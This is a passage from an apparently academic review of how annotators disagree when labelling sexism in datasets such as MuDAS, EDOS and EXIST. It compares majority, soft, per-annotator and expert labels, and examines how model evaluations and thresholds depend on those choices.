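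Some evidence suggests that experience matters. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a study in which people with ties to a community in Chicago labelled texts very differently from trained social work students without such ties. Cercas Curry and colleagues cite a finding that white annotators were much worse than Black annotators at identifying racism against Black people. These results are hard to use as proof, because a difference between groups does not show which group is right, and calling one group worse requires a standard that does not assume the other group's answers are correct.

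Gender is also a poor substitute for a standpoint, since it predicts labels so weakly. Fazelpour and Fleisher accept this and distinguish belonging to a marginalised group from having the insight that its members can gain. This makes the theory more plausible but harder to apply, because recruiters can filter by gender but not by insight. If they judged insight by whether a person gave the right labels, the argument would be circular. Perhaps nobody in the imaginary society has gained the insight yet, in which case even a vote among women would fail.

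EDOS, which had 19 women annotators, is the large sexism dataset that comes closest to this approach. All 12 who answered a survey by Kirk and colleagues had seen others targeted by online sexism, and seven had been targeted themselves. But the guidelines asked the annotators to set aside their personal views. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) criticises this combination because a fixed definition favours the reading that somebody with no stake in the text could reach. The EDOS labels therefore mainly show how a group of women applied a rule, and it is unclear how much their experience contributed.

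### Sexism as something psychologists can measure

Samory and colleagues treat sexism as a construct, an abstract quality like intelligence or anxiety that researchers measure indirectly. Psychologists have developed questionnaires about sexist attitudes since the 1930s and tested whether they measure what they are meant to measure. Samory and colleagues collected 941 statements from these questionnaires, then removed 72 duplicates and 105 other statements, some of which were too specific to one country or religious setting. Of the 764 that remained, 536 express sexism and 228 express the opposite.

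One of the researchers, who had a background in social psychology, sorted statements from seven of the scales into four categories. Five crowd workers then sorted 91 of the statements into the same categories. The last column shows how often the workers' majority choice matched the researchers' choice.

| Category | Example, in paraphrase | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural expectations | A woman should not seem smarter than her date | 92% |
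| Stereotypes and comparisons | Men make better leaders | 100% |
| Endorsement of inequality | Employers should prefer men for many jobs | 43% |
| Denial of inequality and rejection of feminism | Women use equality to demand special favours | 53% |

The last two percentages come from only 7 and 15 statements. The workers generally put these statements in one of the other sexist categories, so the disagreement was about the kind of sexism. They labeled only one of the 91 statements as not sexist. It says that the modern girl is entitled to the same freedom as the modern boy, so the crowd seems to have caught a mistake in the researchers' list.

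Samory and colleagues later added categories for phrasing, because a gendered insult can be sexist without stating an opinion. They used the codebook to relabel tweets from older datasets. Of 1,356 tweets that earlier researchers had labeled as hostile or benevolent sexism, only 461, or 34%, were sexist under the new codebook. Some of the others were merely rude, such as a wish that a female television host would be hit by a bus. Samory and colleagues call the old labels mistakes, which is fair for tweets that fit no definition of sexism, but for others the earlier researchers may have correctly applied a different definition.

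The codebook's advantage is that it does not depend on a vote. Under the codebook, "A good wife asks before she applies" would count as a behavioural expectation no matter how many people considered the comment harmless. Researchers can also test annotators' competence by checking whether they understand the categories.

The main objection is that a scale that is valid for measuring people's attitudes is not necessarily valid for labelling texts. A good scale measures how sexist a person's attitudes are by which statements they agree with. A statement can be useful for this without being sexist every time somebody writes it. For example, the neosexism statement that many women see sexism in innocent comments may express prejudice in one conversation and be a fair observation in another. Samory and colleagues acknowledge that the scales measure attitudes rather than online behaviour, and that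 some are dated.

Scales also leave room for political disagreement about what counts as sexism. The codebook classifies an example tweet calling feminism a "poison of victimhood" as sexist. Under the Heriot-Watt instructions, criticism of feminism as a theory is not sexist. Two groups of annotators could each follow a different one of these documents perfectly, reach an alpha of 1 within each group, and give the tweet opposite labels.

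If sexism is a construct of this kind, a majority label is a measurement with both random and systematic error, and adding votes reduces only the random error. The 21 statements that the crowd in Samory's study mislabeled were mostly benevolent sexism or sexism against men, so a larger crowd would probably have mislabeled many of them as well.

### Three hard texts

The differences between these accounts matter most for borderline texts. The next table applies four published standards, read literally, to three such texts. The standards are the instructions printed by Jiang and colleagues, the codebook of Samory and colleagues, the definition in MuDAS, and the question about stereotypes that Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend.

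| Text | Heriot-Watt instructions | Samory codebook | MuDAS definition | Does it refer to a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A compliment that calls women delicate | Probably not sexist | Sexist | Sexist | Yes |
| Religious advice that women should dress modestly | Probably not sexist | Sexist | Unclear | Depends on the reason given |
| A sexist remark quoted in order to condemn it | Not sexist, unless a slur in the quotation counts | Not sexist | Not sexist | Yes |

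In EDOS, "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished" counts as sexist, but the Heriot-Watt instructions require negative sentiment, and the sentence sounds affectionate. A careful worker could have rejected the gold label by reading the instructions literally, or accepted it by considering what the compliment implies. The sentence is arguably sexist because "delicate" describes women as weak, and a person who needs cherishing seems less fit to lead or to decide for herself. But the speaker may intend only affection, and many women would take it that way. Cercas Curry and colleagues would answer that neither intention nor offence matters if the stereotype is present. On their account, and on that of Samory and colleagues, a majority that labels the sentence not sexist is mistaken. A perspectivist would conclude from the vote only that people disagree about the sentence.

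Bazaid and Zubiaga give religious advice about women's dress as an example of text that annotators can disagree on even if they agree about insults. They also found that GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI language model, often called such advice sexist when the majority of annotators did not. Giving the model the annotators' definition made this less frequent but did not eliminate it. Bazaid and Zubiaga call this over-flagging, which assumes that the majority label is correct. Under the codebook of Samory and colleagues, advice that tells women how to behave because they are women is a behavioural expectation, so the model could be right and the three annotators wrong.

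The writer's reason also matters. "Cover up, because men cannot control themselves" relies on a stereotype about men and makes women responsible for men's conduct. Advice that asks the same modesty of men and women does neither. The instruction that women should dress modestly because God requires it falls between these two. Someone who thinks different duties for men and women are unjust will call it sexist. A believer may reply that different duties do not imply different worth. Better instructions can make annotators label this text consistently, but whoever writes them has to take a side first. A platform that operates in both London and Riyadh cannot avoid the choice by taking a vote, because the result would depend mostly on where it recruited the voters.

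"My manager told me women can't do maths. Unbelievable." contains a stereotype and rejects it. The question about stereotypes gives the wrong result here if annotators take it literally, because the text does refer to one. Samory and colleagues avoid this by asking whether the text directly states a sexist opinion. They also let annotators answer that they cannot tell without context, which helps when a person quotes a remark and adds no comment.

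Small cues can change how annotators read such texts. Samory and colleagues collected tweets containing the words "call me sexist, but". In a pilot, annotators tended to assume that whatever followed the phrase was sexist, so the researchers deleted it before the main labelling. In the remark about maths, the word "Unbelievable" makes the text seem less sexist, and the label should arguably change if that word is removed.

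Of the three texts, this one gives the least reason to doubt that a correct answer exists. Almost anyone who understands that the writer is condemning the remark will agree that the post is not sexist, so disagreement mostly comes from misreading. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) supports this with tweets about British politics. For each of 510 tweets, three experts in gender studies chose the label "sexist", "anti-sexist" or "neutral". They sometimes disagreed about whether a tweet was neutral, but no tweet received both "sexist" and "anti-sexist" labels. In a yes/no dataset, anti-sexist tweets share a label with tweets that have nothing to do with sexism or, if the annotators react to the quoted words, with the remarks they condemn.

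## Labels that keep the disagreement, and when one label is still needed

Dataset builders have to decide what to store when annotators disagree. One Saudi comment in MuDAS states that a wife's duty is obedience and raising the children. Two of the three annotators called it sexist and the third did not, so its majority label is "sexist". There are at least four alternatives to storing only the majority label, and each suits a different source of disagreement.

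### One comment with votes of two to one

| Method | What the dataset holds for this comment | Disagreement it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Sexist | Random mistakes |
| Soft label | 67% sexist | Any kind, if the annotators are careful and a fair sample of some population |
| Per-annotator labels | Yes, yes, no | Lasting differences between people |
| Severity ratings | For example 2, 1 and 0 on a scale up to 4 | Different thresholds |
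| Expert adjudication | The expert's answer | Misreadings of a written rule, or gaps in it |

A soft label is the share of annotators who chose each answer. To see how a model learns from it, let p be the probability the model gives to "sexist" and s the target, which is 1 for the majority label and 2/3 for the soft label. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy loss:

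loss = −s × ln(p) − (1 − s) × ln(1 − p)

| Model's probability of "sexist" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 67% | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.54 |

With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the predicted probability of "sexist" approaches 100%. With the soft label, the loss is lowest at 67% and becomes large as the prediction nears certainty. The soft-label loss equals the average of the losses on the three separate votes, so the model trains as if it had seen the comment three times, twice marked "sexist" and once "not sexist". The soft label does not record who cast which vote, and it gives a careless vote the same weight as a considered one.

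A per-annotator model keeps track of who gave each label. All annotators share one network that processes the text, but each has a separate output trained only on that person's labels. For this comment, two outputs have the target "sexist" and the third has "not sexist". On a new comment, the model predicts a label for each of the three annotators, and an engineer can count these to get a majority label or the share of "sexist" predictions. This method requires many labels from each person. Each MuDAS annotator labelled more than 2,000 comments, which is plenty, but a crowd worker who labels only 50 texts provides little training data.

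Severity ratings change the question annotators are asked, rather than the model. Suppose all three annotators consider the comment mildly sexist, but the third says "yes" only to worse ones. On a scale from 0 to 4, all three might choose 1, and the disagreement would disappear. If the third annotator instead regards obedience as a legitimate religious duty, they will rate the comment 0 and the disagreement will remain. People can also use the numbers differently, so a scale does not remove every difference in threshold.

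In expert adjudication, which EDOS used, someone who knows the guidelines decides the split cases. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, found that the resulting labels matched a simple majority vote on 96.6% of posts. The experts overruled the majority on the other 3.4%, or roughly one in six of the contested posts. Pandya and her colleagues warn that adjudication can build one expert's biases into the labels. None of these methods supplies missing context, which requires a better display of the conversation.

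### Why three votes make a noisy soft label

A soft label from three votes can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, but the share of all possible annotators who would vote "sexist" could be anything from 0% to 100%. If every share were equally likely beforehand, two "sexist" votes out of three would put the true share between about 19% and 93% with 95% probability. The standard error of a 67% share is 27 percentage points with three votes, 10 points with 23 and 5 points with about 89.

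Whether annotators will be unanimous is just as uncertain. A comment that 80% of possible annotators would call sexist will get a split vote almost half the time, so whether it counts as contested depends partly on which annotators happen to label it.

This noise matters less for training than for interpreting individual labels. Over thousands of comments, percentages that are too high and too low largely cancel out, so the model can still learn the general pattern. But "67%" on one comment is not a reliable estimate of public opinion about it.

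### Three ways of training on MuDAS

Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models, MARBERT and AraBERT, separately on majority labels, soft labels and per-annotator labels. Both are encoders, relatively small models that engineers fine-tune (train further) on labelled examples. The test set had 1,347 comments from all three dialects. The table gives macro F1 against the majority label and the average gap between the predicted and actual share of "sexist" votes.

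| Training labels | Macro F1 | Average gap in vote share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.765 | 25 points |
| Soft | 0.774 | 23 points |
| Per annotator | 0.774 | 22 points |

Bazaid and Zubiaga made 16 comparisons with majority-label training, across models and test sets, and found no clear difference in macro F1 in any of them. The gap in vote share changed clearly in only five comparisons. It shrank in four and grew in one.

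The averages hide a trade-off. Soft-label training brought predictions closer to the votes on contested comments in seven of eight combinations of model and test set, but moved them further from the votes on unanimous comments in six. A general drop in confidence would produce this result. A model that predicts a label with 70% confidence instead of 95% will be closer to the votes when one annotator dissented and further from them when nobody did, even if it cannot distinguish contested comments from unanimous ones.

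The models' predictions gave little indication of which comments were contested. Bazaid and Zubiaga measured how often a model's predictions would rank a random contested comment as more doubtful than a random unanimous one. Guessing gives 50%. The encoders reached 58% to 67%, compared with 59% to 60% for a simple model that only weighs which words occur. Soft-label models sometimes did better than marking every comment as contested, but only by marking too many. AraBERT marked 56% of the Egyptian test comments as contested, when 25% were.

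Part of this failure was unavoidable, because chance partly determines which comments are contested. If each comment had three randomly drawn annotators and the population shares followed a smooth curve fitted to the MuDAS votes, even a model that knew every share exactly would score only about 84%. In fact, the same three people annotated all the comments in each dialect, so a model could in principle do better by learning their habits, but the best encoder scored well below 84%.

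Another reason to use soft labels is fairness to annotators in small groups. In *Assessing Fairness in Machine Learning*, van Raalte (2024) trained hate-speech models on both kinds of label. By two standard fairness measures, the soft-label models were less biased against demographic subgroups of annotators. Their overall predictions were no better, so comparing accuracy alone would not show this difference.

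### Models with similar scores and opposite errors

Bazaid and Zubiaga also tested GPT-5.6 Terra, giving it instructions and a few examples instead of training it on the dataset. Its macro F1 was close to that of the encoders trained on majority labels, but it made different mistakes.

| | Fine-tuned encoders | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.76 and 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Flagged, when no annotator had | 12–14% | 18–23% |
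| Flagged, when all three annotators had | 78–80% | 93% |
| False alarms as a share of all errors | 42–58% | 71–86% |

A single coder sorted 245 of the errors by type. GPT-5.6 Terra alone wrongly flagged 89 comments, of which 35 were religious advice or advice on modesty and 22 were neutral debate about roles, money or law. All three annotators had labelled 23 of those 35 as not sexist. The encoders alone missed 73 sexist comments, most often ones containing a generalisation within a longer story (21) or a statement of how women should live (20). All three annotators had flagged 35 of those 73, so not all of the misses were borderline cases.

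These models would score about the same on a leaderboard, but users of a platform would notice the difference at once, because one model would delete religious discussion and the other would leave up comments about a wife's duty to obey.

All the models made more errors on contested comments. The encoders and GPT-5.6 Terra disagreed with the majority label on 30–45% of contested comments and 9–23% of unanimous ones. A randomly chosen annotator also disagrees with the majority on a contested comment a third of the time, so many of these "errors" match the outvoted annotator's label. The coded errors included 19 insulting generalisations about women that the majority had labelled not sexist, and one annotator had called 14 of them sexist.

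The same drop appears in English. Leonardelli and Casula (2023), in *DH-FBK at SemEval-2023 Task 10*, scored their model separately on EDOS test posts with different levels of agreement. Its macro F1 was 0.896 on the 3,115 unanimous posts and 0.676 on the 885 others. For the "sexist" class alone, F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.55. Training the model to predict the annotators' level of agreement as a side task raised the overall score only from 0.831 to 0.837. A single score for the whole test set hides how much worse the model does on disputed posts.

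Language models are increasingly used as judges in place of human annotators. On the Moroccan test comments, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with two annotators on 83–85% of comments but with the third on only 73%. The first two had flagged 53–54% of the comments, and the third had flagged 35%. The encoders agreed with all three about equally often. A single figure for agreement with the majority would not show whose standard a model is closest to. Anyone using a language model as a judge should therefore compare it with each annotator separately, and check false alarms and misses on contested and unanimous texts.

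GPT-5.6 Terra's estimates of how many annotators would say "yes" are not a substitute for the annotators' actual votes. The estimates were fairly close on average, with a gap of 20 points from the actual vote share, smaller than any encoder's. But they were little or no better than the simple word-based model's at identifying the contested comments.

### EXIST and scoring against vote shares

Since 2023, EXIST, an annual competition in sexism detection, has asked participants to predict the share of annotators who chose each label. Six people, chosen to vary in gender and age, labelled each tweet. In *Overview of EXIST 2025*, Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2025) describe a hard evaluation, which compares a system's single answer with the majority label, and a soft evaluation, which compares its probabilities with the annotators' vote shares.

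Each tweet has six annotators, so some votes end in a three-three tie. The organisers drop these tweets from the hard evaluation. If people were evenly divided about a tweet, its annotators would tie 31% of the time. Hard scores therefore leave out many of the tweets for which a single label is least defensible.

The 348 English annotators worked in 58 groups of six, and each group labelled its own batch of about 57 tweets. The annotators' "yes" rates ranged from 10.5% to 93.0%. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* sorts them into three clusters by how they labelled, with average "yes" rates of 22%, 44% and 64%. Gender, age, ethnicity, education and country did not predict an annotator's cluster. A dataset with equal numbers of men and women can therefore have a very uneven mixture of strict and lenient annotators.

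Some of the disagreement may come from the question. In EXIST, "yes" covers tweets that are sexist and also tweets that describe or criticise sexism. A woman's account of a man groping her on the underground should get a "yes", but an annotator who answers the more natural question, whether the tweet itself is sexist, would say "no". In a soft label, this misunderstanding would look like a difference of opinion.

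About 57 labels per person is hardly enough to train one output per annotator, so the same study trained one language model per cluster. When the researchers trained these models further on only the tweets that divided the clusters, the models exaggerated their clusters' tendencies. The lenient cluster's model flagged 1.5% of tweets instead of about 22%, and the strict cluster's model flagged 95% instead of 64%. Adding tweets the clusters agreed on fixed this, which suggests that a per-group model needs to learn what its group shares with others as well as how it differs.

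Rankings depend on the scoring method. According to Bazaid and Zubiaga, the team with the best hard score in 2023 came only 14th to 16th in the soft evaluation. *AI-UPV at EXIST 2023* (2023) describes a cross between the two methods, in which that year's organisers compared systems' single labels with the vote shares. The best system that gave single labels scored 57.3, while the best that gave probabilities scored 64.2. A single label cannot match a split vote, so it loses points on every contested tweet.

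On the 2025 leaderboards, some runs' ranks changed much more than others between the hard and soft evaluations. The run GrootWatch_1 came first in the soft evaluation of tweets and 16th in the hard one, but 11 of the 15 runs ahead of it in the hard ranking had not entered the soft evaluation. Among runs that entered both, it would have been fifth in the hard ranking. The run UMUTeam_2 moved much further, from 11th in the hard ranking to 41st in the soft one.

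Even that fall depends on how one measures closeness to the votes, so researchers who keep the votes still have to choose what counts as a good prediction. The official measure, ICM-Soft, weights a predicted share by how unusual such a high share is in the dataset. Plaza and colleagues also publish each run's cross-entropy, the quantity in the training formula above. By cross-entropy, UMUTeam_2 would have been fourth and GrootWatch_1 eleventh, leaving out two runs with scores better than a perfect answer would get.

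The 2026 competition covered only memes and videos. Its organisers also recorded brain activity, heart rate and eye movements while people viewed the material. The EXIST website counts 1,306 runs from 122 teams, of which 40% gave soft predictions, up from a third in 2025. The problem remains difficult. *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026* (2026) reports a normalised score of 0.32 out of 1 for a soft-label system that classified the intention of memes. Giving every meme the same overall distribution of answers would have scored 0.28.

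### What aggregation does to minority judgements

To find out which judgements a majority vote removes, Pandya and colleagues built versions of two datasets using the least popular answer for each text instead of the most popular one. The datasets were EDOS and 5,700 texts from the dataset of Samory and colleagues, which had five annotators per text. They do not propose this as the best way to label texts.

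The clearest losses are among the 11 subcategories of EDOS. The table gives the share of posts in five that Pandya and colleagues consider harder to identify and more harmful than casual insults.

| Subcategory | Least popular answer | Majority | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of harm | 2.5% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Dehumanisation and sexual objectification | 10.3% | 6.5% | 5.7% |
| Backhanded compliments | 3.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
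| Condescending explanations or advice | 4.6% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Supporting the mistreatment of individual women | 5.4% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| All five | 26.1% | 10.9% | 12.0% |

One post joked about a woman's crash by praising her as a stunt driver. The majority called it a descriptive attack, and the minority called it a backhanded compliment. Both answers are reasonable, but a post can have only one label, and the more obvious category tends to win. Majority voting shrinks any category that people choose rarely and inconsistently, whether they are perceptive or mistaken.

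In the texts from Samory and colleagues, using minority labels instead of majority ones raised the share labelled "sexist" only slightly, from 31.5% to 34.3%. But the annotators were unanimous on just 66% of texts, and choosing the minority answer reverses the label on all the others. About 18% of texts must have changed to "sexist" and about 15% to "not sexist". For example, a text that four of five people called sexist becomes "not sexist". The minority rule is therefore a poor way to protect people who are sensitive to sexism. Labelling a text "sexist" whenever at least one annotator calls it sexist would do that more directly.

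After training, the gap between the two versions grew from 3 percentage points in the labels to about 12 points in one model's predictions and 20 in another's. Pandya and colleagues conclude that training can amplify the bias of an aggregation method. The minority labels were also much harder to learn, with a macro F1 of about 0.68 compared with 0.83, so some of the extra "sexist" predictions may be errors by a model that learned the labels poorly.

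To check whether minority answers were mistakes, an expert examined 100 contested posts from each dataset and judged the disagreement valid in 69% of the texts from Samory and colleagues and 76% of those from EDOS. The standard was lenient, because a label counted as valid if somebody could explain and justify it. Only one expert made the judgements, and nobody applied the same test to the majority labels. GPT-3.5 agreed with the expert 87% of the time, but labelling every disagreement valid would have matched the expert about 72% of the time. The result is still good evidence that many outvoted answers deserve review, and that about a quarter or more do not.

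### When one label is still needed

A soft label only postpones the choice of a cut-off. If the label records that 67% of annotators called a comment sexist, the platform still has to decide whether to delete the comment, attach a warning or show it to fewer people. The MuDAS votes show how much the outcome depends on the cut-off.

| A comment counts as sexist if | Share of MuDAS comments |
|---|---|
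| At least one annotator says so | 58.5% |
| At least two say so | 42.3% |
| All three say so | 24.3% |

The majority rule is the middle option among possible thresholds for labelling a text sexist. Pandya and colleagues suggest that a live stream with no tolerance for sexism might act on a single objection, while a large general network might want to be confident that most users would object. If a dataset's builder publishes only majority labels, neither platform can apply its own threshold to the annotations.

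Consistency is the strongest reason for a single label under a written rule. When a vote decides borderline posts, two users who write the same words may get different decisions depending on who was on duty. A rule lets the platform treat them alike, explain the decision and hear an appeal. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines raised agreement enough to make consistent decisions realistic.

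Sending contested posts to experienced reviewers would be a sensible compromise, since most posts need no discussion. But in the MuDAS results, no model could reliably predict which comments people would dispute. Until models improve, a platform would have to find disputed posts by collecting more than one human judgement.

Dataset builders can publish both the original votes and a single label, along with the rule used to derive the label from the votes.

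### What a dataset with low alpha should report

The MuDAS paper is a good model of reporting. The table lists what a reader needs, using the MuDAS figures as an example. Bazaid and Zubiaga do not give the k-rater reliability, so that value comes from the Spearman-Brown formula.

| Information | MuDAS | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Every individual label, with a code for each annotator | Available on request | Recalculating any coefficient and finding unusual annotators |
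| Prevalence, and how the texts were sampled | 42.3% sexist after over-sampling | Judging whether skew explains a low alpha |
| Unanimity and more than one coefficient | 65.9%; Fleiss' kappa 0.53; Gwet's AC1 0.56 | Checking whether the result depends on the coefficient |
| k-rater reliability | About 0.77 for the average of three votes | Judging the combined labels |
| Who the annotators were and how they were chosen | Nine Prolific workers, aged 20 to 31, matched to the dialect | Deciding whose views the labels represent |
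| Each annotator's rate of "sexist" labels | 32.4% to 55.3% | Detecting different thresholds |
| Accuracy on clear cases and consistency on repeats | 98.3% and 93.4% | Separating carelessness from disagreement |

The last row matters most when alpha is close to zero. Those checks would have made the low agreement at Heriot-Watt much easier to interpret. The report should also include the instructions word for word, because a different definition can change the labels as much as different annotators can.

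A low alpha rules out some uses of a dataset but not others. The main Heriot-Watt study is an extreme case.

| Claim | Support from the main Heriot-Watt study |
|---|---|
| The crowd flags originally positive texts more often than negative ones | Good, because noise averages out over 1,600 texts |
| Workers who resent feminism use the label less | Limited, because there were only 42 workers in the analysis |
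| Most such workers would call this particular text sexist | Poor, except where the vote was lopsided |
| This particular text is sexist | None from the votes alone |
| One model detects sexism better than another | Poor, unless the difference is large |

Engineers most often want to use the labels to compare models. Random label errors shrink the measured difference between two models. If 30% of yes/no labels were wrong at random, a real difference of 10 percentage points in accuracy would appear as 4 points. A larger test set makes that smaller difference easier to detect. But if the errors follow a pattern, such as labelling every text with a swear word as sexist, a model that makes the same errors will score higher, and a larger test set will only make the wrong ranking look more certain.
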